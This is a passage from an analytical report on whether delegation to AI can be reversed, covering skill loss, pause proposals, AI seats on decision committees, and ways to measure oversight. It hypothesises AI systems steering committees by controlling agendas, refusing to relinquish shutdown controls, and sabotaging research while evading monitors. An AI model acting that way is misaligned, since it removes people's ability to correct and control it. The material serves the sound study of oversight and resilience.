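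Agreement need not stay that slow. Once public anger made the matter urgent, Parliament took about ten weeks to pass a law clearing hundreds of postmasters. AI could draft such a law overnight, work out whom it would hurt and help the two sides find a compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build and test tools for this before they need them, and to remove rules that would stop governments from using such tools. But they expect human brains and fixed schedules to limit good decisions even with superintelligent advisers. Some of those limits are deliberate. A notice period, for example, gives the public time to object, so a government that abolished it to keep up with AI would remove one way people find mistakes.

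MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all of this to better AI later on, because some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them and some solutions will stop being available. For example, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the winner has little reason to agree afterwards. They recommend preparing early, which would be worth doing even if growth turned out to be ordinary, but they don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall.

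### Would a slow transition be safer?

A very fast transition to AI would begin with plenty of experts who had done the work themselves, because skills fade over years and professions shrink only as people retire. If something went badly wrong in the third year, these experts could still recognise it, and many could take their old jobs back. This counts against the simple view that the faster AI takes over people's work, the harder mistakes are to correct.

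We can compare two cases for the hypothetical profession from earlier, which had 1,000 experts and halved its intake of trainees. AI takes over during five years of 30% growth in the first case and during 25 years of 3% growth in the second. In both, the work that needs an expert's attention grows as fast as output.

| | Fast transition | Slow transition |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 3.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
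| Experts left at the end | 1,000 | 700 |
| Work per expert | 3.7 times as much | 3.0 times as much |

The burden on each expert is similar in both transitions, but for different reasons. In the fast one, all the experts are still there, but the economy has grown so much that they are short of time. In the slow one, a third of them have left without being replaced, and many of the 700 who remain will have spent most of their careers watching AI do the work. The table counts only the number of experts, so if those who remain have also lost some of their skill, the slow transition is worse than it looks.

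A pause would therefore help much more in a fast transition, because experts who have fallen behind can catch up if the work stops growing. In a slow transition, people in a profession may lose a skill altogether, and they would need years of training before a pause was any use. They would do better to keep practising and hiring beginners, and they would have time to realise this.

A slower transition still has other advantages. It lets people see a few failures before the same system is used everywhere, and it leaves time for elections and court cases. Experts' knowledge can also become outdated even if they forget nothing. Someone who understood the AI systems of 2026 perfectly might not understand those of 2028 if they worked differently. A fast transition also gives experts only a few years to act. If people had not fixed the errors or arranged to preserve their skills by then, they would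 be short of both time and skill.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He believed there was now plenty to learn, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wanted the public to have time to decide how to use AI.

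On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then, WPXI reports. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six months to a year.

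Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed about how long the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project's model suggests a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so they can start the training run in January with better methods than they had in November.

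The project's forecasters expect more from waiting periods, in which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and suggests making every company wait 60 to 90 days at first.

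| Waiting period | Delay to AI that can take over AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, which assume that companies follow the rule throughout. The forecast for the longer period also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A wait can delay the later milestone by more than the length of the wait, because each delayed model also starts helping to build the next one later.

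These delays are all short compared with the time institutions need, since even five months is less than a third of the 18 months that agreement takes in the example above. But a pause's value doesn't depend only on its length. Anthropic could use the six weeks to find a way thieves might steal its model, or a fault in its training methods, and correct the problem before building on it, even if the next model follows soon after. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, which could matter more than the delay.

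Sceptics doubt that the delay harmed the company much. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in October, before listing its shares, and that the products it was selling had all come out on schedule. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors approved, but they clearly did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a leading company can pause briefly without much harm, but we can infer little from it about a pause long enough for a rival to overtake the company.

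Lifland doubts that short pauses by one company, or even one country, will be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and wants the United States to halt AI research and development as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does favour coordinating with China, but says this is difficult because it is hard to check whether each side is complying.

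The same difficulty arises with a single company. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would let them confirm that a training run had not started. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. For the United States and China, Amodei mentions only steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. Either government could use it to tell the other about a failure, but not to check whether the other had slowed down.

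## When can delegation no longer be undone?

Anthropic could easily delay its training run because nobody depended on the new model yet. Taking back work that AI already does is harder. People may no longer know how to do the work, or stopping may cost too much. Those who benefit from the arrangement may be able to block any change. The tools for stopping, such as the software that controls access to a system, may themselves be automated. Any of these can make a reversal slow and expensive, but something more is needed to make it impossible.

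### What would make each barrier permanent?

A lost skill is lost for good only if nobody can teach it and nothing remains to learn it from. In the skill model of Park and colleagues, recovering from almost no skill takes about 1/(αε), where α is how fast people learn and ε, set at 0.01, is their capacity to relearn from nothing through education. That comes to 100/α. But this is only the pace at the very start. If people stop using AI altogether, the model's equation for skill (H) becomes

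dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

and learning speeds up as skill returns. Skill then climbs from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α. If α is 0.5 a year, that means about nine years instead of 200. Making ε ten times smaller would add less than five years. Skill never returns only if ε is exactly zero, which would mean no teachers, no textbooks and no AI that could give lessons.

This calculation assumes that people have stopped using the AI. In the model they usually wouldn't, because delegation keeps growing as long as AI is better than they are. They are trapped mainly by what they would lose by stopping.

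Going back is worthwhile when

(h − b) / r > S

where h is the yearly harm from an AI system, b is its yearly benefit, r is the interest rate and S is the one-off cost of going back. Suppose a system brings a country £10 million of benefits a year and does £14 million of harm, and the interest rate is 5%. Ending it is worth £80 million, so the country should stop if going back costs £60 million. If it waits until so much else relies on the system that going back costs £120 million, it does better to live with the harm.

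It need not stay stuck, because S can fall. AI agents rewrote Bun in 11 days, and such tools could make it much easier to leave a bad program or supplier. But this would help people switch between AI systems more than it would help them take work back from AI.

Lost output would make delegation permanent only if people could not survive the loss, even spread over time. Fast growth could make that more likely. Suppose that everything an economy adds over ten years depends on AI, and that people working without it could produce only what they produced before. After ten years of 3% growth, abandoning AI all at once would cut output by 26%, about as deep a fall as America's in the Great Depression. After ten years of 30% growth, it would cut output by 93%, and people might starve. A country could still withdraw AI from one field at a time, unless the fields depended on one another so closely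 that it could not change one without the others.

People who benefit from delegation can block a reversal for as long as they hold power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that after a coup, the new rulers could replace even their loyal supporters with AI. To stay in power permanently, these rulers would also have to avoid falling out with one another, keep control through every succession, and face no threat from foreign states. AI might help with all three, but even very stable rule can end.

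The last barrier is that an order to stop has to pass through intermediaries before it takes effect. *AuthorityLens* (2026) gives a method for examining this in systems of AI agents. It lists important outcomes, such as a payment reaching a client's account, and finds the smallest groups that could bring each one about. This shows whether a single member could produce an outcome alone and whether any group could produce it at all.

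The same test works for the outcome "the system is off". Two engineers may be able to shut a system down together, but if an AI checks their identities and can refuse them, every group that can stop the system includes an AI. The groups can also change with the circumstances. For example, a firm might require a manager's approval by day and let an agent act alone at night, so *AuthorityLens* collects the groups across many operating states.

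Automated controls make delegation permanent only if the AI refuses to give them up and nobody can get around it, for instance by cutting the power or withholding spare parts. If many automated systems failed together, the difficulty would be restarting the work without them rather than stopping them.

### A committee of seven

Blocking and automated controls both raise the question of who can settle a decision. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a collective decision if they agree. It is minimal if removing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

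People can lose influence when organisations remove them from decisions, when AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, or when AI shapes the options people see.

In a committee of seven that decides by majority, any four members can settle a question. There are 35 ways to choose four people from seven, so the committee has 35 minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace people.

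| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

The first AI member removes more than half of the all-human coalitions, though people still hold six of the seven seats. With three AI members, people can decide alone only if all four of them agree. With four, people can no longer decide alone, and the AI members can form a majority without them. A minimal coalition has four members throughout, so tracking only its size would not reveal these changes.

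A committee shrinks when members leave and nobody replaces them. As it goes from seven members to five, three and then one, the number of minimal coalitions falls from 35 to ten, three and one, and the number of votes needed for a majority falls from four to one.

That last committee has reached what Moon and Boudreaux call the end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. The coalition's members can pass anything together, and nothing can pass unless they all agree. Majority rule among seven members has no such coalition. Members 1 to 4 are decisive, and so are members 4 to 7, but the two groups share only member 4, who can't decide anything alone.

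The end state resembles a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. If a voting rule always turns members' rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ignores irrelevant options when comparing two others, then one member must be a dictator. *Fuzzy Arrovian Theorems when preferences are complete* (2021) shows, for a related setting, that the decisive groups, whose members can settle the outcome by agreeing, form a structure called an ultrafilter. In an ultrafilter, the members that any two decisive groups share are also decisive, so in a finite committee the overlaps narrow to one member. Majority rule needs no dictator because it can produce inconsistent rankings. Arrow's theorem therefore only helps to describe the end state and doesn't predict that committees with AI members will drift towards it.

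Reaching the end state also doesn't prove that nobody can reverse it. The last person left on the shrunken committee might gladly invite the others back. If a parliament appoints the committee, it can replace AI members even if they object. But suppose the seven-member committee controls its own membership by majority vote. With three AI members, the four people can still vote one of them out. With four AI members, the three people need an AI's vote. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the membership looks cautious, but it can make an early mistake harder to undo, because removing an AI then takes five votes and people lose the power to do it by themselves when the third AI joins.

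Counting coalitions can also understate AI's influence. If the three AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they need only one person to agree. If each of the four people is equally likely to vote either way, the AI members win 15 times out of 16. Three people who always voted together would have the same advantage, but copies of a model may vote alike without arranging it.

### Control of the agenda

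An AI system can steer a committee without having a vote, for example by leaving out options. Boudreaux told RAND that this would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the missing options. An AI system can steer a committee even when its members know about every option.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a legislature in which one agenda setter makes every proposal. In each round, members vote on whether to replace the current policy with the proposal. The paper's example has three voters and four policies, and it also works for a seven-person committee choosing between four budgets.

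| Members | Preferences, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Two people | D, A, B, C |
| Two people | B, C, D, A |
| Three people | C, D, A, B |

A seven-member committee currently uses budget D. An AI system drafts the proposals, and it ranks the budgets A, B, C, D from best to worst. In each of three rounds, it proposes the highest-ranked budget that can win a majority against the current one. It starts with C, which beats D by five votes to two. B then beats C by four to three, and A beats B by five to two. The committee ends up with A, although all seven members prefer the original budget, D.

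Members can't avoid this outcome even if they foresee it. If they reject C in the first round, two rounds remain, which is enough for the system to take them from D to C and then to B. Five of the seven prefer A to B, so they vote for C, knowing that it leads to A.

Ali and colleagues prove that this works, given enough rounds, exactly when a condition they call manipulability holds, meaning that for every policy except the agenda setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. This is common when a group divides money or settles three or more separate issues at once, but not when it decides a simple question, such as the level of one tax. The agenda setter also needs a deadline. Earlier research they cite found that the setter loses much of its power if members can keep reopening the question. In the example, anyone who could propose a return to D after the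 last round would win by seven votes to none.

The right to add options and reopen decisions may protect people better than another seat on the committee that makes those decisions. That right is less useful if people need the same AI system to work out what the options are.

### What happens when people go back?

In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to pen and paper. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but restoring nearly all the systems still took about four months. The attack cost the service tens of millions of euros.

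The shipping company Maersk recovered faster from the NotPetya attack of June 2017. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then its chairman, said at Davos that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that staff working by hand had kept shipping volumes within about 20% of normal. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Maersk also needed luck, because the only intact copy of a crucial network directory was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

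The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. The new lessons took only a few hours of class time. The skill had never disappeared, since merchant navy officers had kept learning it.

All three organisations managed to go back, but under fairly easy conditions. The hospitals and Maersk needed to work by hand only until their computers worked again, and many of their staff already knew how. They also didn't have many times more work than people could handle. These were failures of ordinary computing, so they are weak evidence about whether a hospital could go back after its doctors had relied on AI diagnoses for twenty years.

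Reluctance to work without AI appeared much sooner than any inability to do so. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by randomly deciding which of their tasks they could use it for. The study began in August 2025 and had 57 participants with a median of ten years' experience. An increasing share of programmers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. When METR surveyed programmers, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks they did not want to do without AI out of the study. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

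Programmers who had also taken part in an earlier study finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because people held back the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour, which may explain some of this reluctance. It believes the reluctance affected only a minority of programmers and tasks.

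These programmers could still work by hand, but the study shows how unattractive that had become. A firm that wanted to stop using AI would need its staff to cooperate, and some might leave for a rival that let them keep using it.

### What would safeguards preserve, and who would have to agree?

For fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in every decisive coalition. If the committee with four AI members needed the support of at least two people to pass anything, the number of minimal coalitions would fall from 35 to 22, and any two of the three people could block a decision.

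The human members still could not pass anything without an AI's vote, including a motion to remove one of the AI members. Their veto could block new mistakes but not undo old ones. If the committee had to renew each AI system's authority every two years, two people could end that authority by refusing. They would need a replacement ready, or the refusal might shut down something vital.

Requiring a minimum level of human participation slows decisions, and it protects very little if tired people approve everything. A legislature could impose this requirement on a whole industry, so that careful firms would not lose business to careless ones. For weapons, rival states would have to agree to the requirement, and each would struggle to check that people were really making the other's decisions.

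Regular drills without AI would preserve skill and show what a reversal would involve. Suppose AI makes a team ten times as productive, so a day without it produces 90% less. One such day in 20 reduces total output by 4.5%, and one in every five-day week reduces it by 18%. However good AI becomes, the percentage of output lost cannot exceed the percentage of time spent on drills.

One day a week without AI matches the 20% share that Park and colleagues tested in their simulations. They also found that periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much skill, so even unplanned outages may have some value as practice. In research they cite on airline pilots, manual flying skills held up well, but 38% of pilots failed basic tests of whether they understood their situation. A hospital drill should therefore include diagnosing patients as well as filling in paper forms.

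A manager can order a drill, but staff may resent it, as METR's programmers did, and customers have to accept slower service during it. Hospitals would also have to decide how much risk to patients is acceptable in a drill, and might prefer simulations for the most dangerous work.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it requires experts, knowledge of how the institution works, and procedures for deliberating. Employing ten specialists at £100,000 each would take 2% of an agency's £50 million annual budget. The agency's leaders could approve this themselves, but they would have to defend the expense every year in which nothing went wrong. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argues that the central goal of AI policy should be the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and criticises governments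 for waiting to see what happens.

Keeping records costs less than keeping people, but companies may have more reason to object to it. Fujitsu's logs helped clear the postmasters only after a court case revealed them. A law would have to require companies to keep records that people can read without the AI system in question, and to let outside investigators see them. Companies with the most to hide would probably object most, but others would also worry about trade secrets, customers' privacy and lawsuits.

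Emergency controls also need to work without the system they are meant to stop. An operator could keep a manual switch and test it every year, though each test would cause some downtime. Other organisations that rely on the system would have to agree to the test and prepare to manage without the system for a few hours.

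## What would count as early evidence of a loss of control?

Drills, specialists and manual switches cost money every year, so the people who pay for them will want evidence that control is weakening. A good indicator has to differ between delegation that is going well and a loss of control. Many of the figures researchers propose, such as growing use of AI, would look the same in both cases. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost any power that matters, and many would be glad of the help.

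The best indicators measure whether people can still correct errors, however much work they delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. An indicator also has to specify whose control it measures. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that one group can have it while another has lost it. For example, a bank might quickly fix any AI error that costs it money, while its customers struggle to get errors in their accounts corrected.

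### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Benjamin Boudreaux told RAND that one trend to watch is how often people override an AI's recommendations. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that people will intervene less in organisations that make AI easier to deploy without setting firmer limits on its authority. A fall in overrides could mean that people have stopped checking, or that the AI makes fewer mistakes. The invented figures below assume that people override the AI only when it is wrong.

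| | At first | Later, if the AI has improved | Later, if the reviewers have got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in which the AI makes an error | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Share of those errors that people catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Work that people override | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Work with an error that gets through | 2% | 0.5% | 8% |

The override rate falls from 8% to 2% whether the AI improves or the reviewers get worse. But a quarter as many errors get through as before if the AI improves, and four times as many if the reviewers get worse. A manager could find out which had happened by planting 50 known errors in the work. Careful reviewers would catch about 40, and reviewers who had stopped looking closely would catch about 10.

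Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends comparing the override rate with a separate measurement of the machine's error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors isn't really reviewing it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate can mislead too. A reviewer who rejected 8% of the work at random would have the same override rate as the careful reviewers in the table, but would miss 92% of the errors. A test should therefore include correct work, to measure how often reviewers reject it.

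Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures for Anthropic's coding tool in which two measures of human oversight conflict. Experienced users let the agent act without asking permission in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Yet they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned when to step in, but neither rate measures how many of the agent's errors they caught.

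Asking people how well they are doing is no more reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident while missing faults because they ran generic checks instead of looking for specific evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI for signs of disempowerment, such as beliefs drifting away from reality. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users rated those conversations favourably. Counting approvals doesn't help either, because a person who routinely approves everything provides no oversight, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes.

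### Indicators for each step of correction

A society can notice errors well and still be unable to undo them, so each step of correction needs its own indicators.

| Step and indicator | How to measure it | What could mislead | What would count against the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticing:** catch rate on planted errors | Mix known errors into real work, and test people with and without AI help | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | The rate stays high for years, including among new staff |
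| **Noticing:** time from error to discovery | Trace each error back to the date it entered the work | Errors that nobody has found yet are missing | Each year's errors come to light as quickly as those of earlier years |
| **Noticing:** who finds serious errors | Record who first reported each one | Outsiders may find fewer because they have lost access | Insiders and outsiders search separately and mostly find the same errors |
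| **Finding the cause:** staff who can explain the work | Question them without AI help | They may study just before the test | Randomly chosen teams can explain what they approved |
| **Agreeing:** time from discovery to repair | Record the first report and the lasting repair | A quick patch may leave the cause in place | Repairs stay quick even when they are expensive or embarrassing |
| **Agreeing:** human share of decisive coalitions | List the groups that can settle each decision | People may have the votes but follow the AI's advice | People can still decide alone, and they reject bad advice in tests |
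| **Carrying out:** success of drills without AI | Switch the AI off and measure output and errors | Veterans may do all the difficult work | Teams of recent recruits succeed too |
| **Undoing:** share of harmful deployments withdrawn | Follow every deployment that investigators find harmful | Investigators may miss the worst ones | Owners withdraw even profitable systems that many people rely on |

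Planted errors are a good test only if people miss them about as often as they miss the AI's own errors. Ghanem proposes a ratio for checking this:

ρ = share of work with an error that gets through / (AI's error rate × share of planted errors missed)

Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of its work and reviewers miss 20% of planted errors. If they also missed 20% of the AI's own errors, 2% of the work would contain a missed error, and ρ would be 1. If a thorough investigation finds missed errors in 5% of the work, ρ is 2.5, and reviewers are missing half of the AI's errors. Ghanem expects ρ to be higher when reviewers see the AI's verdict before forming their own view, and says the idea would be refuted if the order made no difference. Ghanem also recommends keeping the planted errors secret and changing them regularly, because anyone who learns what they are can prepare for them.

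A reviewer can also catch an error and then do nothing about it. A commenter on the LessWrong post says planting errors doesn't reveal failures caused by the institution, such as a slow response or a refusal to act for fear of liability. Postmasters noticed Horizon's errors quickly, so only the time from discovery to repair would have revealed the problem. The number of complaints can also mislead, because people may not know how to complain or may be afraid to. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests also tracking how long complaints take to resolve, how many succeed and how often the same problem returns, and checking that someone new re-examines each case.

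People can appear to be finding errors faster simply because AI is producing more work. Suppose half of all errors are found after a month and the other half after three years. If output is steady, the errors found in any year will have gone unnoticed for about a year and a half on average. If output doubles every year, the three-year-old errors found now come from a time when output was an eighth as large, so month-old errors greatly outnumber them. The average falls to about five months, even though each kind of error takes as long to find as before. An organisation can avoid being misled by grouping errors by the year they entered the work and re-examining samples of old work.

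Comparing the errors found by insiders and outsiders can give a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose a company's staff find 60 serious errors, and outside researchers find 40, of which staff had already found 20. Since staff had found half of the errors that outsiders found, this suggests they find about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 120. The two groups have found 80 between them, so about 40 remain. If staff had already found only 5 of the outsiders' 40, the estimated total would be 480. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The estimate would be too low if both groups searched with the same AI model, since they would tend to miss the same errors.

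The share of identified harmful deployments that are withdrawn can rise because people have become worse at recognising harm. Suppose ten AI systems are doing harm. If investigators identify eight and the owners withdraw six, the withdrawal rate is 75%, and four harmful systems stay in use. If investigators identify only three and the owners withdraw all three, the rate is 100%, but seven harmful systems stay in use.

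Humans could still make up 100% of decisive coalitions after they had stopped deciding anything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which elections continue but representatives approve whatever algorithms recommend. To check for this, someone could run an exercise in which coalition members receive an AI briefing that leaves out a good option or recommends a poor one, and see whether they object.

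### Testing whether people understand what they approve

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it for perhaps 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They would have to explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail, but not why a large AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully understands that. If they failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work until its staff understood it.

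If a share p of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 17 audits, that chance is 99% if a quarter of the work would fail, and still 58% if only 5% would. A single failure is therefore a reason to look more closely, but auditors would need to count failures over several rounds to tell whether understanding was declining.

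Companies already track measures that are easier to collect, such as how often people comment on one another's code or intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues say these can help people decide where to audit but can't replace an audit. People may intervene because they understand the code or only because its output looks wrong, so steady figures don't prove that anyone understands it. In the open-source AI projects the researchers studied, people still reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use, but wrote less than half as many comments per line as in early 2024. No company has yet tried the audits, and the auditors might depend on the companies for access or income.

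### How useful are the published proposals?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each of the three systems they worry about. For the economy, these include AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they include the share of popular content that AI creates and how many people have close relationships with AI. For politics, they include the complexity of legislation and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes. They also want to track links between the systems, such as AI's role in lobbying.

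Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, so they would rise whether delegation was going well or badly. More complex laws might mean that members of parliament no longer understand what they pass, or that AI helps them write and check more precise rules. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and say that how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence is an open research question. Labour's share of GDP is more relevant if people's leverage depends on their work. But if voting is enough to protect people, as Goldstein and Salib believe, that share could fall a long way without any loss of control. The influence of democratic procedures comes closest to showing whether delegation is going well or badly, but someone would still have to work out how to measure it.

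*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website inspired by the same worry, gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. It has the same limitation, but such figures can show where people delegate most and therefore where tests are most needed.

Moon and Boudreaux say that there are no widely accepted measures of the erosion of human decision-making. They want researchers to test how AI systems affect decisive coalitions, and organisations and governments to follow the results over many years. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess what each new model might do to human decisions. The proposed test of whether an organisation could restore human decision-making is the most useful, because it directly measures the ability to reverse course.

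*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies. The aim is to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. One metric is the number of incidents in which an AI tries to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. For another, the company tells an AI to attempt sabotage in a controlled test and records how often its monitors catch the attempt.

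Chan and colleagues say their measures work best in combination. For example, suppose a company records 20 real incidents one year and 10 the next, while its monitors' catch rate in tests falls from 80% to 20%. The official count has halved, but the true number of incidents has probably doubled, from about 25 to about 50. These estimates would be too low if an AI hid real sabotage better than the sabotage it was instructed to carry out in tests.

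Chan and colleagues rate both of these measures as hard to collect, along with one that tracks faults in AI's work and how long they take to find. Surveys of staff and standard tests of AI ability are much easier to run, but are weaker evidence of whether people would catch a mistake. Companies may want to keep the most revealing results private, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

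Other projects assess companies or AI models rather than people's ability to correct errors. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) includes an indicator for whether a company has different levels of oversight, but a company can have clear rules about who decides and still have reviewers who fail to catch errors. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants behave in ways that support people's ability to shape their own futures, but a society that widely uses such assistants could still lose the skill or leverage to change course.

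### Would a warning come in time?

AI may produce many of these measurements itself. Chan and colleagues, for instance, suggest using it to record how researchers spend their time. Suppose an AI checker finds half the faults in a company's products, and then an update makes it find only a quarter. The number of recorded faults would halve, and managers might think quality had improved. People can guard against this by planting faults they created without the AI, as long as some people still know enough to do so.

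*Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines what public sources can reveal about a loss of control. It says outsiders can follow job advertisements for safety staff or notice when companies' public statements change from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven". But only people inside an institution can tell whether an AI system's advice has departed from what its commanders want, or whether the system now makes more decisions than it was meant to.

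*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) warns that by the time a loss of control is evident, it may be too late to prevent. A decline in results is especially likely to appear late. In the model of knowledge collapse, shared knowledge was already shrinking while decisions were still better than before AI. In the profession that halved its intake, the number of trainees would have given the first warning, followed by the number of experts and then the quality of their work.

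Even a good indicator needs enough data to reveal a slow decline. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors at first, and their catch rate falls by five percentage points a year. With 100 planted errors in each annual test, even a ten-point gap between two tests could be due to chance, so the decline would probably not be clear until three years after the first test. If economic output grew by 30% a year, it would have more than doubled by then. With 1,000 planted errors in each test, the decline would probably be clear after one year. Larger tests are therefore an inexpensive way to gain time to respond when the economy is growing quickly.

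Christiano warned that managing small failures well may prevent the moderately serious accident that would show something is wrong. A long period without such an accident could therefore mean that the whole system is sound, or that only a rare combination of failures could now get past its safeguards. Drills that simulate several failures at once, such as a faulty AI update on a day when the backup system is also down, can help show which is true.

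Someone also has to act on the warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to use indicators of AI progress to inform continuing assessment, not to trigger an automatic response. Bodkin and colleagues instead want a bad audit result to have consequences that the company has accepted in advance. Both can be right, because a high score on an AI benchmark has many possible implications, whereas a team that can't explain what it has approved clearly has a problem. Agreeing on the response beforehand also makes it harder to explain away a bad result, as the Post Office did with complaints about Horizon.

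## What does the evidence to the end of 2026 show?

Few organisations have published results from tests like these, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys, company records, experiments and reported incidents. It shows that delegation is growing and that people have often been slow to notice when AI went wrong. In several cases, correction took days or weeks once somebody with authority had noticed the problem.

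### How much work do people delegate, and how much goes unchecked?

The polling company Gallup regularly asks American employees how often they use AI at work. Andy Kemp reports its 2025 figures in *AI Use at Work Rises* and those for February 2026 in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
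| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use of AI doubled in little more than a year, but five out of six employees still do not use it every day. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The leading AI laboratories are far ahead of everyone else, since AI already writes most of their code. AI is therefore taking over most programming at a few companies, but it is a long way from taking over most cognitive labour in the economy as a whole.

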